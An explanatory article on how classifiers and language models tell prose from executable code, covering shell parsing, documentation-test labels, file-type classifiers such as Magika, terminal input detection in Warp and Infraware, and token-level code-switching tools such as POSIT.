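# How language models decide whether text is prose or executable code

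## When is a string prose, and when is it code?

A large language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next. The text is usually a mixture of prose, which people write in a natural language for other people to read, and code, which is text in a formal language that a program can run. Code includes shell commands and database queries as well as languages like Python. A program that runs code is called an interpreter. The mixture rarely comes with reliable labels, and the characters alone do not always show whether a string is prose or code. For example, `who am i` is a question in English and also a working Unix command that prints the user's login name, terminal and login time.

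On its own, the command `who` lists everyone logged in to a machine. The Open Group's *who*, a page from the 2001 edition of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, defines `am i` and `am I` as optional words that limit the list to the person asking, so the command works even with the "I" capitalized as in English. GNU's *who* documents the version common on Linux, which accepts any two extra words for the same purpose, so `who ate lunch` works as well as the traditional `who am i`. The help text that Arch Linux publishes gives "mom likes" as another usual choice.

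Whether the string is prose or code therefore depends on its context. It is a question in a novel and a command after a shell prompt. In a terminal that accepts both chat and commands in one input box, it could be either, so the software has to infer which. In a Unix textbook, it is an example of a command and is not being executed.

### Four properties that come apart

Someone who calls a string "code" may have any of these in mind:

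1. Appearance: the string looks like code to a reader.
2. Syntax: it parses, meaning that the grammar of some formal language accepts it.
3. Intent: its author meant a program to run it.
4. Execution: a program will in fact run it.

At a shell prompt, `who am i` has all of them except appearance. As a line of dialogue it keeps only its syntax.

Two texts can look alike even though only one is valid code. In *The Shakespeare Programming Language*, Hasselström and Åslund (2001) describe a language they invented in which every program looks like a play. The characters are variables. A noun is worth 1, or −1 if it is unpleasant, and each adjective in front of it doubles the value. "You lying stupid fatherless big smelly half-witted coward!" therefore sets the character being addressed to −64, because "coward" is worth −1 and the six adjectives double it six times. The description of a later interpreter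 for the language, on the Python package index PyPI, includes a warning that Shakespeare's actual plays are not valid programs.

Text that looks like code but does not parse is much more common. In *From Query to Usable Code*, Yang, Hussain and Lopes (2016) ran parsers on about 3 million snippets from accepted Stack Overflow answers. Of the Python snippets, 76% parsed and 26% also ran without an error. For JavaScript, the figures were 66% and 20%. Only 4% of the Java snippets parsed.

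The Java figure is less damning than it looks. One of the failures was `List<?> list = (List<?>) object;`, a valid Java statement that failed because the parser accepts only whole files, with statements inside a class. More than a third of the Java snippets were also single words, which are not valid Java, whereas Python parses a lone `banana` as an expression and raises an error only when the code runs and nothing has that name. Much of the gap between the languages thus reflects what each parser accepts as a complete program. A snippet can also fail because it was sent to the wrong parser. *Geographic Variation in Stack Overflow Code Quality* (2026) used an automatic detector to identify the language of each block of code in Stack Overflow answers, and the detector was right about nine times in ten on hand-checked samples. It labelled one C# statement as SQL (the usual language for database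 queries) because the statement contained a query.

Syntax alone is a weak test for code, because almost any string is valid in some programming language. Beatnik, a joke language from 2001, treats any sequence of English words as a program and picks each operation by the word's Scrabble score. Whitespace, another joke language, ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, so a program can be hidden in the spacing of another text. A more useful test is whether a string parses in the language of the interpreter likely to receive it.

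A shell can accept an ordinary English sentence as a command. GNU's *Simple Commands*, part of the manual for the Bash shell, defines the most common kind of command as a sequence of words separated by blanks, the first of which generally names the program to start. "Please delete the old logs" fits that definition, even though its author never meant it for a shell. Bash parses the sentence, looks for a program called `Please`, finds none and runs nothing. It returns status 127, which GNU's *Exit Status* gives as the number for a missing command. "find the missing invoices" would start a program, because `find` exists, and that program would look for three directories named `the`, `missing` and `invoices`.

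A string's appearance also doesn't show whether its author meant it to be run. The string `rm -rf /` looks like code, and any Unix shell would parse it as an instruction to delete every file on the machine, but a tutorial may include it only to warn readers never to type it.

People who write software manuals run into these distinctions so often that they have built labels for them. Rust's *Documentation tests* explains how rustdoc, the documentation tool of the Rust programming language, can extract the samples from a manual, compile them (translate them into machine code, which fails if they contain certain errors) and run them, to check that they still work. The author of a sample can change this with a word at the top of the block:

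| Label | What the author is declaring | What rustdoc does in a test |
|---|---|---|
| `text` | This is not code | Leaves it alone |
| `ignore` | This is Rust, but incomplete, or pseudocode | Leaves it alone |
| `compile_fail` | This contains an error on purpose | Compiles it and expects a failure |
| `no_run` | This is correct, but should not run here | Compiles it and stops |
| none | Nothing | Compiles and runs it as Rust |

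In Rust documentation, a code sample marked `no_run` has valid syntax but is not executed. Rustdoc treats code blocks as Rust by default, so if an author formats a paragraph of plain English as a code block and forgets the `text` label, rustdoc passes it to the Rust compiler.

Python's *doctest* tool identifies code by its appearance alone. It searches a file for passages that look like an interactive Python session, in which each command follows the prompt `>>>`, and executes them. The file can be plain text. If someone pastes an old session into their notes and a colleague later runs doctest on the notes, the commands will execute even if the writer meant them only as an illustration. The writer can prevent this by marking an example with `SKIP`, which leaves it in the text but stops doctest from running it.

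### One file, several languages

The properties are harder to assign when one kind of text sits inside another. This short Python file, `accounts.py`, is ordinary in that respect:

```python
# Delete every account that has been idle for a year.
QUERY = "DELETE FROM accounts WHERE idle_days > 365"

def is_idle(days):
    """Tell whether an account counts as idle.

    To check the example: python -m doctest accounts.py

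    >>> is_idle(400)
    True
    """
    return days > 365
```

The first line is an order in English, which Python discards because `#` opens a comment. The second line contains a complete SQL command for deleting records. Python stores it as a string named `QUERY`, and it deletes nothing until another line sends it to a database. The passage between triple quotation marks is English documentation that contains two more pieces of code. One is a shell command for a human reader to type. The other, `is_idle(400)`, is an example that Python keeps as text but doctest executes.

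Whether a line is live therefore depends on which interpreter reads it. Delimiters are characters (or, in a language model's input, special units of text) that mark where a stretch of text begins or ends. In this file, they include `#`, the quotation marks and `>>>`. A boundary judgment is a decision about exactly where prose stops and code starts, or the reverse, and a reader of `accounts.py` has to make several in a dozen lines.

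In real files, prose and code can be nested in several layers. *Preprocessing Source Code Comments for Linguistic Models* (2022) reproduces a comment from the mathematics package SageMath whose English text contains Python snippets and a formula, and also follows the layout rules of a documentation tool. The paper excludes such comments as unusable for training a model of English, and treats separating mixed natural and formal language as an open problem.

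*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes code as carrying two channels at once. The formal channel determines what the computer does, and the natural-language channel, made up of comments and names, explains the code to other programmers. On this view, even a line of code without comments has prose in its names. Renaming the function `is_idle` to `f` throughout a program doesn't change how it behaves, but it removes a human reader's quickest clue to what the function is for.

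Anyone who labels such text by hand needs a rule for the nested cases, and there is no standard one. In *Identifying non-natural language artifacts in bug reports*, Hirsch and Hofer (2021) studied reports that mix English descriptions of software faults with pasted code, logs and error messages. They knew of no agreed definition of natural language for such reports, so they chose one that relies on where the text came from. Anything the reporter copied from a tool counts as an artifact, including English comments in pasted code. Text the reporter typed counts as natural language, even if a sentence has a variable name in the middle. *Natural Language or Not (NLoN)* (2018), an earlier attempt to sort lines this way, also counted mixed lines as natural language, though its reviewers prompted the idea of giving them a separate class.

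Using their rule, Hirsch and Hofer each labelled the same 100 reports (1,816 lines) and agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Most lines were easy to label, but on ambiguous ones, one researcher tended to choose "artifact" and the other "natural language", so their disagreements reflected different thresholds rather than careless mistakes. The reporters' own formatting was also an unreliable guide. In a sample of 300 reports with no marked code block, 18% contained artifacts.

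### What a language model has to go on

A person with `accounts.py` open usually knows where the file came from and what they are about to do with it. A language model has to work from the text it receives, as a sequence of tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In next-token prediction, its basic operation, the model uses the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the step.

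After `who am i`, a question mark would suit prose, and so would "to judge". A line break and a login name would suit the record of a terminal session. A good prediction depends on which kind of text this is, and probability theory allows one to write the dependence as a weighted sum:

P(next) = P(prose) × P(next | prose) + P(code) × P(next | code)

Each term is also conditional on the preceding text. After twenty pages of a detective novel, P(prose) is close to 1 and the login name is very unlikely. Nobody programs this sum into a model, and a model can predict well without computing the two weights separately. The formula also treats every string as either prose or code, although `accounts.py` is not simply one or the other. Still, it shows how predictions can depend on mode inference, the model's implicit estimate of whether the text is prose or code.

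A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers. Each of the model's layers, of which there are often dozens, then adjusts the list using the lists for earlier tokens. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. A neuron is a single unit within a layer that computes one number, which may be large for some inputs and near zero for others. To find out whether hidden states encode the distinction between prose and code, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts "prose" or "code". If the probe does well on text it wasn't trained on, the hidden states contain that information. Testing whether the model uses the information requires a different experiment.

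Linguists describe mixed text in terms of registers and code-switching. A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as a news report, a forum post or a manual. Code-switching is alternating between two languages within one conversation or sentence, as Spanish-English bilinguals sometimes do; "code" here means a language, not a program. Sitaram, Chandu and colleagues (2019) suggest in *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* that a change of register within one language could count as an extreme case of code-switching, and they list Linux command lines among the registers people have invented for dealing with machines.

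The distinction between prose and code matters more when software acts on the model's output. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a shell or a database, so part of what it writes goes to an interpreter and part goes to a person. A person who gets a command instead of an explanation can ask again, but an interpreter applies its grammar to whatever it receives, regardless of what the writer intended. An explanatory sentence sent to Bash will often fail with status 127, but if its first word names a program, that program starts. If the agent instead writes a command in its reply without running it, nothing changes, and the user may believe the job is done. The agent also reads files, web pages and messages full of commands that other people wrote for other purposes, and it has to avoid running most of them.

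## How do ordinary classifiers tell prose from code?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Text editors use classifiers to choose syntax colours for a file, email services use them to scan attachments, and some terminals use them to decide whether a line is a request in ordinary language or a shell command. The Unix command `file`, which identifies a file's format from its contents, is more than fifty years old. Some language models have neurons that respond to code, but an ordinary classifier is much smaller than a language model, and it is easier to see which features of the text determine its label.

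### Six surface cues

| Cue | Why it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | Formal languages mark structure with brackets, semicolons and operators, where English relies on words and their order | `git status` has none, and "files > 1 GB" has an operator |
| Indentation | Programmers indent nested blocks, and Python requires it | A single line has no nesting, and people also indent poems and outlines |
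| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | English sentences need them, and most formal languages have little use for them | Comments are full of them, and terse requests like "restart nginx" leave them out |
| Keywords and command names | A formal language uses a small set of fixed words again and again | Many are English words: `find`, `make`, `while`, `return` |
| Identifier style, such as `idle_days` or `idleDays` | Names in most languages can't contain spaces, so programmers join the words | Prose about software mentions the same names, and so do brands like YouTube |
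| Repetitiveness | Programmers reuse the same patterns, which makes code easier to predict | A short line has too little text to measure, and contracts are repetitive too |

A classifier with plenty of text doesn't need every cue, such as indentation or identifier style. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (Nandan, Brautbar and Raff, 2026) describes a neural network classifier built at the security company CrowdStrike. Before the network receives a file, a short program removes the indentation by stripping the spaces from the start of every line. It also removes most of the identifier style by splitting names such as `sub_part` and `camelPart` into separate lowercase words. It keeps symbols such as `==` and `(`.

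The classifier still scored an F1 of 0.99 on Python, a language in which indentation is part of the grammar. F1 has a maximum of 1 and combines precision, the share of files labelled Python that really are Python, with recall, the share of Python files that the classifier finds. The classifier had up to 8 kilobytes of each file, so keywords and punctuation could make up for the missing indentation. A line typed into a terminal may contain only one or two cues.

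Code is more repetitive than prose, and researchers have measured the difference by training a model to predict each token in a large collection of text. They record the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. By that measure, *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found code to be about 8 to 16 times more predictable than English. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports a gap of 2 to 5 bits across five programming languages, three natural languages and three kinds of model. Each bit doubles the number of options, so the gap is a factor of 4 to 32.

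Brackets and semicolons only partly explain why code is more predictable than English. When researchers removed the markers of syntax from both kinds of text, the gap grew to between 4 and 8 bits. The 2018 study attributes a good part of the difference to the stricter grammar of programming languages, and suggests that the rest may come from code being harder to read and write. To explore that idea, it examined English that also takes extra effort, including writing by second-language speakers, legal texts and NASA directives. All of these were more predictable than ordinary English and less predictable than code. A classifier that treated predictability alone as a sign of code would therefore be more likely to mistake a contract for code.

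### Adding up the cues

Cues often conflict. "find the largest files" opens with the name of a Unix command, but it also contains "the". A standard way to weigh the two is to start with the odds that a line is prose and multiply them by a factor for each cue:

new odds = old odds × P(cue | prose) / P(cue | code)

Each cue multiplies the odds of prose by how often it appears in prose divided by how often it appears in code. Suppose, using illustrative numbers throughout, that people using a certain terminal type four requests in English for every command, so the odds start at 4:1 for prose. A command name is three times as common at the start of a command as at the start of a request, so `find` multiplies the odds by 1/3, lowering them to 4:3. "The" is five times as common in requests, so it multiplies the odds by 5, raising them to about 6.7:1, or an 87% probability of prose.

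Now the person adds `| sort`. The pipe character passes the output of one command to another and is rare in English, so it gets a factor of 1/20. The odds of prose fall to 1:3, which makes the probability of code 75%. This is an estimate of what the person meant. The line may still be a poor command, because `find` would treat the next three words as directory names.

The starting odds matter as much as the cues. In a terminal where people type four commands for every request, the same factors give "find the largest files" a 71% probability of being code.

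Multiplying the factors assumes that the cues are independent within each kind of text. For example, it assumes that requests starting with "find" are no more likely than other requests to contain "the". Statisticians call a classifier built on this assumption naive Bayes, and here the assumption is false. People asking a computer in English to find something often write "the" soon afterwards, whereas a real `find` command takes directory names and options, which rarely include the word "the". After "find", the right factor for "the" is probably well above 5.

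The assumption can also lead a classifier to count the same evidence twice. `sort` is a command name too, and multiplying by another factor of 1/3 for it would lower the odds to 1:9 and raise the probability of code to 90%. But in a shell, a command name follows nearly every pipe, so `sort` adds little evidence beyond the pipe itself.

One remedy is to replace the separate factors with a single score for the whole line. A programmer can train one model on prose and another on code, then divide the probability the prose model assigns to the line by the probability the code model assigns to it. Because each model predicts a token from the ones before it, this ratio reflects which words tend to appear together. It also makes better use of predictability, since a contract may be easy to predict in general but is still easier for the prose model.

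### Hand-written rules

Infraware is an open-source terminal for managing cloud servers that sends commands to a shell and requests to a language model. Infraware's *Input classification*, the source file that decides between them, contains no probabilities. It applies a series of rules and stops at the first one that fits. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. The line starts with `?`, or has a question mark anywhere and no shell operator such as `|`, `>` or `;`: prose.
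2. The first word is on a list of 180 command names, or is just one or two lowercase letters: command.
3. The line starts with a question word or a phrase like "can you", or contains "please", "show me" or an article, and has no shell operator: prose.
4. The line has an option such as `-f` after the first word, starts with a path or a variable, or contains a shell operator: command.
5. The line contains a character outside the basic English set, or has at least three words: prose.
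6. Anything else: command.

The order of the rules produces some odd results:

| Input | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| who am i | command | `who` is on the list |
| find the largest files | command | `find` is on the list |
| is the server down | command | "is" has two lowercase letters |
| Is the server down | prose | The capital letter gets it past rule 2, and then "the" decides |
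| show me files > 1 GB | command | `>` cancels "show me" |
| aws s3 ls | prose | `aws` is not on the list, and there are three words |

The last is a common command for listing files in Amazon's cloud storage, the kind an Infraware user might type.

In the odds calculation, "the" outweighed `find`, but here it can't because rule 2 comes first. According to a comment in the source, articles are weak signals and must not override "an unambiguous command prefix". That works for `mkdir the directory`, one of the file's tests, because few people start an English sentence with "mkdir". It works less well for `find`, `make` or `kill`. The rules treat "kill the process on port 3000" as a command. Bash would reject the four words in the middle and then try to stop process number 3000, which probably has nothing to do with port 3000.

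Rules like these are easy to check and repair because anyone can trace a verdict to the line of source code responsible, and a programmer who disagrees with the verdict can add a test and change the rule. `who am i` already has a test that requires the verdict "command".

### Classifiers trained on files

Magika, a file-type classifier from Google, learns its cues from examples. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (*Magika*, 2024) trained the first version on 24 million files in 113 formats, 43 of them text formats such as Python, HTML and Markdown. Magika reads 512 bytes from the beginning, the middle and the end of a file, however long the file is. A small neural network then gives each format a probability.

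Older tools mostly look for patterns that experts wrote by hand, and a trivial change can defeat them. Fratantonio and colleagues show `file` labelling a short piece of JavaScript as plain text because it has spaces around an equals sign. `file` labels the code correctly when the spaces are removed, although they make no difference to JavaScript. Another tool, guesslang, uses a trained model but has no label for "none of these", so it assigns a programming language even to random characters. The developers of the code editor VS Code, which uses guesslang, had to add rules that penalize the languages it tends to guess wrongly.

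Magika's F1 averaged 99% on 1.2 million test files, but it was 84% on plain text and 92% on Markdown, a lightly marked-up format that programmers often use for documentation. The test set had about the same number of files in every format, so plain text made up less than 1% of it and hardly affected the average. Of the older tools, guesslang had the best average F1 on text formats, at 77% on the ones it supports.

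Magika's "plain text" label doesn't necessarily mean prose. It covers text that fits none of Magika's other formats, and the developers included strings of random characters in its training examples. The label can also result from low confidence. Each format has its own confidence threshold, which the developers set so that about 99% of the files given that label would be labeled correctly. If no format reaches its threshold, Magika returns a generic label, either "plain text" or "unknown".

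Google's Magika was less accurate on files under about 100 bytes, and when Fratantonio and colleagues examined the errors, they found it falling back on its generic labels. A request like "find the largest files" is well under that size, at 22 bytes. According to the documentation for an Elixir version of Magika, which reproduces one of Google's later models, very small inputs get a generic label without the model running. A short string can still be classified correctly if it contains many cues. The project's own description includes a 37-character JavaScript function that Magika labels correctly.

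Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) introduced the first stable version of Magika, which recognizes more than 200 formats. Where real samples of a format were scarce, the developers used Google's Gemini model to translate existing files into it. Users can also choose the confidence level Magika requires before it assigns a label, from "high-confidence" to "best-guess".

Nandan and colleagues tested Magika 1.0.1 against their own classifier on 54 types of text file. Magika's F1 averaged 0.91 and theirs 0.98, but theirs had an advantage because they trained it on files from the same collection as the test files. Both did worst on plain text, where Magika scored 0.31 and theirs 0.79. Nandan and colleagues attribute this to `.txt` files from software projects, which often contain code, such as build commands inside a set of instructions. A classifier that labels such a file as code because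 of the commands could be marked wrong.

These scores all measure something close to distinguishing prose from code, but with only one label per file. Ideally, Magika would label `accounts.py` as Python, which is correct but doesn't show that much of the file is English. Labelling each word separately is a different task, which linguists have developed for code-switching.

### A classifier at the command line

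Warp is a terminal that accepts both shell commands and requests to an AI agent. Its classifier has to distinguish them using only a line or so of text, before the user presses Enter. According to Warp's *Agent Mode*, the classifier comes with the app and runs on the user's computer, and nothing in the input box leaves the machine until the user sends it.

Warp shows users how it has classified their input while they can still change the classification. Warp's *Terminal and Agent modes* describes a label, "agent" or "shell", with "(autodetected)" beside it in magenta. If the label is wrong, the user can switch it with ⌘I on a Mac or Ctrl+I elsewhere, and the choice applies to that entry. In a conversation with the agent, starting a line with `!` forces it to run as a shell command.

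Users can also give Warp a denylist of commands or keywords that it should never interpret as natural language. The list is empty by default, according to Warp's *All settings reference*. An entry on it outweighs every other cue in the line, so if a user added `find`, Warp would treat "find the largest files" as a command, as Infraware does.

Warp's descriptions of the classifier give no error rate, so it is hard to know how often people need these controls. The label helps only users who look at it. Users can hide the bar that displays it, and Warp suggests that those who do consider turning detection off too. Warp says detection is on by default for new users and off for people who had the app before it separated terminal and agent modes, but its settings reference lists the switch for terminal input as off.

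Warp's agent also comes as a separate command-line program, but there detection is off by default. According to Warp, all input goes to the agent unless the user types `!` to enter shell mode for one command. If the user turns detection on, typing `git status` switches the input to shell mode automatically. Short or ambiguous lines still go to the agent, and a single word counts as a command only if the user's shell has a command of that name.

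The only reason Warp gives for this default is that the input is "agent-first". That might matter because people who start an agent presumably type more requests than commands, so the odds start further towards prose. Sending a request to the shell may also do more harm than sending a command to the agent. An agent that receives `git status` can work out what the user wanted, but a shell that receives "kill the process on port 3000" may stop the wrong program.

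Suppose that running a request by mistake is nine times as bad as sending a command to the agent by mistake. Running a line is then worth the risk only if the line is more than nine times as likely to be code as prose, which means a probability above 90%. "find the largest files | sort" has a 75% probability of being code, so it should go to the agent even though it is probably a command. Sending a command to the agent can be the worse mistake if the command contains a password, because the password then leaves the user's computer.

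With detection on, Warp might well treat `who am i` as short or ambiguous and send it to its agent, while Infraware would send it to the shell. A Warp user who wants the login name can type `!` first to bypass detection.

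## What do studies of code-switching and register show about mixed text?

Bilingual writing can change language partway through, as `accounts.py` does. A tweet may begin in Spanish and end in English, for example. Researchers have built programs that label the language of each word in such text, a task they call token-level language identification. Other researchers sort whole web pages by register and let one page have several labels. Neither group set out to study code, but POSIT, a 2020 tool, applies the bilingual methods to English mixed with source code.

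### A label for every word

Classifying the words in bilingual text takes more than two labels, because some words don't belong to exactly one language. *Overview for the Second Shared Task on Language Identification in Code-Switched Data* (Molina, Rey-Villamizar and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2016 contest on Spanish-English tweets that used eight. Two are for the languages, and the others are for words that mix the two, words that could be either, proper names, words from a third language, gibberish, and symbols such as punctuation and emoticons. The paper's example of a mixed word is "ubereando", which adds a Spanish verb ending to "Uber" and means "driving for Uber". *LinCE* (2020), a benchmark that includes Hindi-English and Nepali-English text, uses the same eight labels.

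The scheme also fits developers' messages, with Python in place of Spanish. Here is an invented message about `accounts.py`, labelled by hand: "On Linux, is_idle(400) returns True, so I grepped the list."

| Words | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On, so, I, the | English | Function words with no role in Python |
| Linux | Name | People write it the same way in any language |
| is_idle(400) | Code | It is a complete function call |
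| returns | English | Python's keyword is `return`, and the "s" agrees with the subject |
| True | Code | It is a Python value, and English would not need the capital |
| grepped | Mixed | `grep` is a search command, and "-ped" is an English past tense |
| list | Ambiguous | It could be an everyday list, a Python list or a variable with that name |
| Commas and full stop | Other | They punctuate the sentence |

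The scheme's row for punctuation needs adjusting. Spanish and English both use commas, so a comma doesn't help tell them apart, and the contest labeled it "other". But punctuation is one of the best cues for recognizing code, and the parentheses in `is_idle(400)` are part of the call.

### Evidence from the neighbours

Molina and colleagues give "a" as a word that can be hard to label alone, since it is an article in English and a preposition in Spanish. In "voy a casa" ("I'm going home"), the words on either side make it clearly Spanish. The most popular way to use such evidence among the nine teams in the contest was a conditional random field, or CRF. A CRF scores a whole sequence of labels at once:

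score of a sequence = sum of the word scores + sum of the scores for each pair of neighbouring labels

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that in "voy a casa" the word "a" scores 2 as English and 1 as Spanish, while "voy" and "casa" each score 3 as Spanish and 0 as English. Each pair of neighbours adds 1 point if their labels match and nothing if they differ. If all three words are Spanish, the words score 7 and the pairs add 2, for a total of 9. If only "a" is English, the words score 8 and the pairs add nothing. The CRF therefore labels "a" as Spanish, although the word scores higher as English by itself. A real CRF learns all these numbers from labelled examples.

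A ten-word sentence with eight possible labels for each word has about a billion possible label sequences. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without scoring them all. It moves through the sentence and, for each label the current word could have, keeps only the best sequence ending in that label.

The bonus for matching neighbours makes single-word insertions harder to detect than longer ones. One English word in the middle of a Spanish sentence breaks two matching pairs, so it is labelled English only if its own score favours English by more than 2 points. A five-word English phrase also breaks only two pairs, and the combined scores of its five words can outweigh that loss. Code in a developer's sentence is often a single name, so it is often hard to detect for the same reason.

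The best system in the Spanish-English contest had a weighted F1 score, in which common labels count for more, of 97.3%. A baseline that looked words up in a list scored 82.8%. The winner used logistic regression, a simpler method than a CRF that adds up weighted features, along with a spell checker, a name recogniser and a part-of-speech tagger. A system that combined a CRF with a neural network won the other half of the contest, on Standard Arabic mixed with Egyptian Arabic, with 87.6%. The two varieties share many written words, which makes them harder to separate than Spanish and English.

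### Shared words, names and insertions

No system correctly identified any of the "ambiguous" or "mixed" cases, but this barely affected the 97.3% average because each label applied to only four of the 121,446 words and symbols in the Spanish-English test. Names were much more common, with 2,092 in the test, but they were also hard to identify, and the best F1 on them was 64.5%. A name is weak evidence of the language around it because writers usually keep it unchanged when they switch languages.

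Errors in labelling individual words also accumulate over a message. The contest counted a tweet as code-switched if it had at least one word from each language, so one wrong label is enough to make an all-Spanish tweet count as mixed. The best F1 at the tweet level was 91.3%. The organisers did not score whether systems located the switches correctly, although they suggested doing so in a later contest.

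People disagree about mixed words too. In *TurEngMix*, Dogan, Nguyen-Le and Mendelsohn (2026) studied posts from a Turkish forum whose users often attach Turkish endings to English words, as in "influencerlarımız" ("our influencers"). Two annotators fluent in both languages labelled the same 203 words. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.96 overall but 0.75 for mixed words. One word they disagreed on was "videolar" ("videos"), because "video" has been in Turkish long enough to count as a Turkish word. `grep` poses the same problem in developers' English because some programmers use it as an ordinary verb.

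A labelling program can also rely too heavily on one obvious cue. *EnTaCs* (2026) trained a model to label English and Tamil in messages that spell Tamil with Latin letters. Adding examples in Tamil script made the model worse. The paper suggests that the model learned to identify Tamil by its script and stopped using grammar, the cue it needed for the other messages. Without those examples, it labelled 93.3% of tokens correctly, but its F1 on Tamil in Latin letters was only 0.638. Training on code full of brackets and semicolons could similarly leave a model poor at recognising commands such as `git status`, which contain neither.

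Training a model only on single-language text is not enough for it to label mixed text accurately. *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to label 111 combinations of language and script. The model was first trained on 123 million examples, nearly all of which contained only one language, with every word given the label of its sentence. It then identified the language of whole sentences with 94% to almost 100% accuracy, depending on the test, but its accuracy on individual words in mixed text was only 54%. In its training data, the label had rarely changed within a sentence.

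Hong and colleagues then trained the same model on about 634,000 mixed examples. Some were real code-switched text, and the rest were made by replacing English words with related loanwords in other languages. Accuracy on individual words rose to 93%. The new training data drew on the same collection of text as the test, which probably helped, but accuracy also rose from 77% to 94.5% on a second benchmark. Training on mixed examples alone gave 87% on the first test and 79% on the second, so the pure examples also helped. If the same holds for prose and code, a model trained only on files of pure prose or pure code could classify whole files well but still misplace the boundaries between prose and code within a file.

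### POSIT: treating code as a second language

*POSIT* (Pârțachi, Dash and colleagues, 2020) applied these methods to the text that programmers write to one another on Stack Overflow and mailing lists. It labels each token with its language, English or code, and its role. The role of an English word is its part of speech, such as noun or verb. The role of a code token is its place in the program's syntax tree, the structure a compiler builds to record how the parts of a program fit together. For instance, `is_idle` would be labelled as a function name.

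POSIT's training data contains millions of tokens, too many to label by hand, so the labels came from existing tools. The Stanford part-of-speech tagger labelled the English, and Clang, a compiler for C and related languages, labelled the code in a collection of programs with comments. Stack Overflow snippets are often incomplete, so their labels are guesses made with a rule of thumb based on how frequently each tag occurs.

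POSIT has two parts. The first is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent neural network that reads a sentence one token at a time and carries information forward. One copy reads from left to right and another from right to left, so the model can use the words on both sides of each token. The second part consists of two conditional random fields (CRFs), one for the sequence of languages and one for the sequence of roles. Both use the same LSTM, and training reduces a weighted sum of their errors, with slightly less weight on language. The CRF for roles doesn't receive the language labels, so POSIT can give a word contradictory labels, such as English for its language and variable for its role.

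POSIT's main competitor was a parser for Java discussions on Stack Overflow. In *StORMeD*, Ponzanelli, Mocci and Lanza built it around an island grammar, which has detailed rules for the parts of a text that matter (the islands) and loose rules for the rest. In slides on POSIT, Dash, Pârțachi and colleagues compare the two by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each label so that a common label can't dominate the score. A coin toss between English and code would score 50%.

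| Program and test | Language | Role |
|---|---|---|
| StORMeD, Java posts from Stack Overflow | 71.0% | 61.9% |
| POSIT, the same posts | 81.6% | 85.6% |
| POSIT, Stack Overflow in general | 97.7% | 93.8% |
| POSIT, programs with comments | 99.7% | 98.9% |

The gains that Pârțachi and colleagues report, 10.6% for language and 23.7% for roles, are percentage-point differences between the first two rows. The comparison favours POSIT somewhat. StORMeD was not built to label tokens in this way, so Pârțachi's team had to convert its output, and some of the gap may come from that conversion.

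The scores near 100% are weaker evidence than they look because only about 5% of the test sentences in the two collections contain both English and code. In the other 95%, every token has the same language, so a program could score very well by giving each sentence a single label, without finding any boundaries. POSIT scored 81.6% on the Java posts, where it mislabeled an average of 18% of each language's tokens.

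Dash and colleagues illustrate the task with a sentence from a Linux mailing list: "Where 'real' was added as a parameter to `__copy_instruction`." They correctly label `real` and `__copy_instruction` as code and everything else as English. But they give `real` the role of a string literal (quoted text inside a program), although the sentence describes it as a parameter. The role is wrong because the quotation marks around `real` are ordinary English punctuation, which has a different meaning from the same marks in code.

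POSIT mostly tags the sentence "I tried using tf.nn.convolution() for 6D input with 4D filter." correctly. It labels only the function call as code and tags "input" and "filter" as English nouns, even though both are also the names of Python functions. It makes a small mistake by tagging "with" as a conjunction.

The team also tried POSIT in TaskNav, a tool that searches software documentation for descriptions of tasks. On 30 email threads, the version with POSIT found 97 tasks that the original had missed. Human annotators judged 65 of them reasonable, so about a third were errors.

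POSIT comes closer to the prose/code judgment than any bilingual study, but it measures only part of that judgment. It labels a token by the language it belongs to, regardless of whether a program will run it. For example, `__copy_instruction` counts as code even in an email that nobody would execute.

### Code words in English sentences

In *Code and Named Entity Recognition in StackOverflow*, Tabassum, Maddela and colleagues (2020) treated single insertions as a problem of recognising names. They identified which tokens refer to something in software, and to what kind of thing, rather than which language each token belongs to. They released 15,372 sentences labelled with 20 kinds of entity. One difficult word is "list", which can refer to a data structure or be the name of a variable.

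SoftNER, a recogniser built by Tabassum and colleagues, combines two parts. One estimates whether a token is code from the token alone, which works for `is_idle` because it is unlikely to be anything else. The other is a version of BERT, a language model that represents each token using the words on both sides. That context can help with "list", which may be an ordinary word or code. Training this version on 152 million Stack Overflow sentences raised F1 by 10 points over the standard BERT. SoftNER's overall F1 was 79.1%.

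That score is well below most of POSIT's, but SoftNER's test is harder. It gives no credit for correctly labeling the many ordinary English words around an entity, and it requires choosing among 20 kinds of entity. The gain from Stack Overflow text suggests that a model needs training on sentences in which programmers use words like "list", as well as on code.

### Registers: several labels for one document

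A web page often serves several purposes, and a single label would describe only one of them. In *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) released the Multilingual CORE corpora, which contain 72,504 web documents in 16 languages, labeled by register. The 25 labels cover nine broad registers, such as narrative and how-to, and 16 narrower ones, such as news report and recipe, but none is for source code.

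One of their examples is a Swedish blog post. The writer describes a breakfast that kept them full while picking berries in the forest, then gives the recipe for scrambled eggs with tomatoes and basil. The post is a hybrid, meaning it has more than one register, in this case "narrative blog" and "recipe". Each of these narrow labels also adds the label for its broader category, so the post has four labels.

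The classifier estimates a probability for each of the 25 labels separately and keeps every label whose probability is above a threshold, so a page can be both a recipe and a blog. It can also get only a broad label. Henriksson and colleagues give only a broad label to an appeal to eat less meat on Mondays, which is clearly meant to persuade but fits none of the narrower kinds of persuasion.

The study's best-known result is an F1 of 79%, averaged over English, Finnish, French, Swedish and Turkish. The study reports this score for a model trained only on documents with one register and tested on all documents. The same kind of model scored 77% when trained on all documents. Larger models and models that read more of each page did no better.

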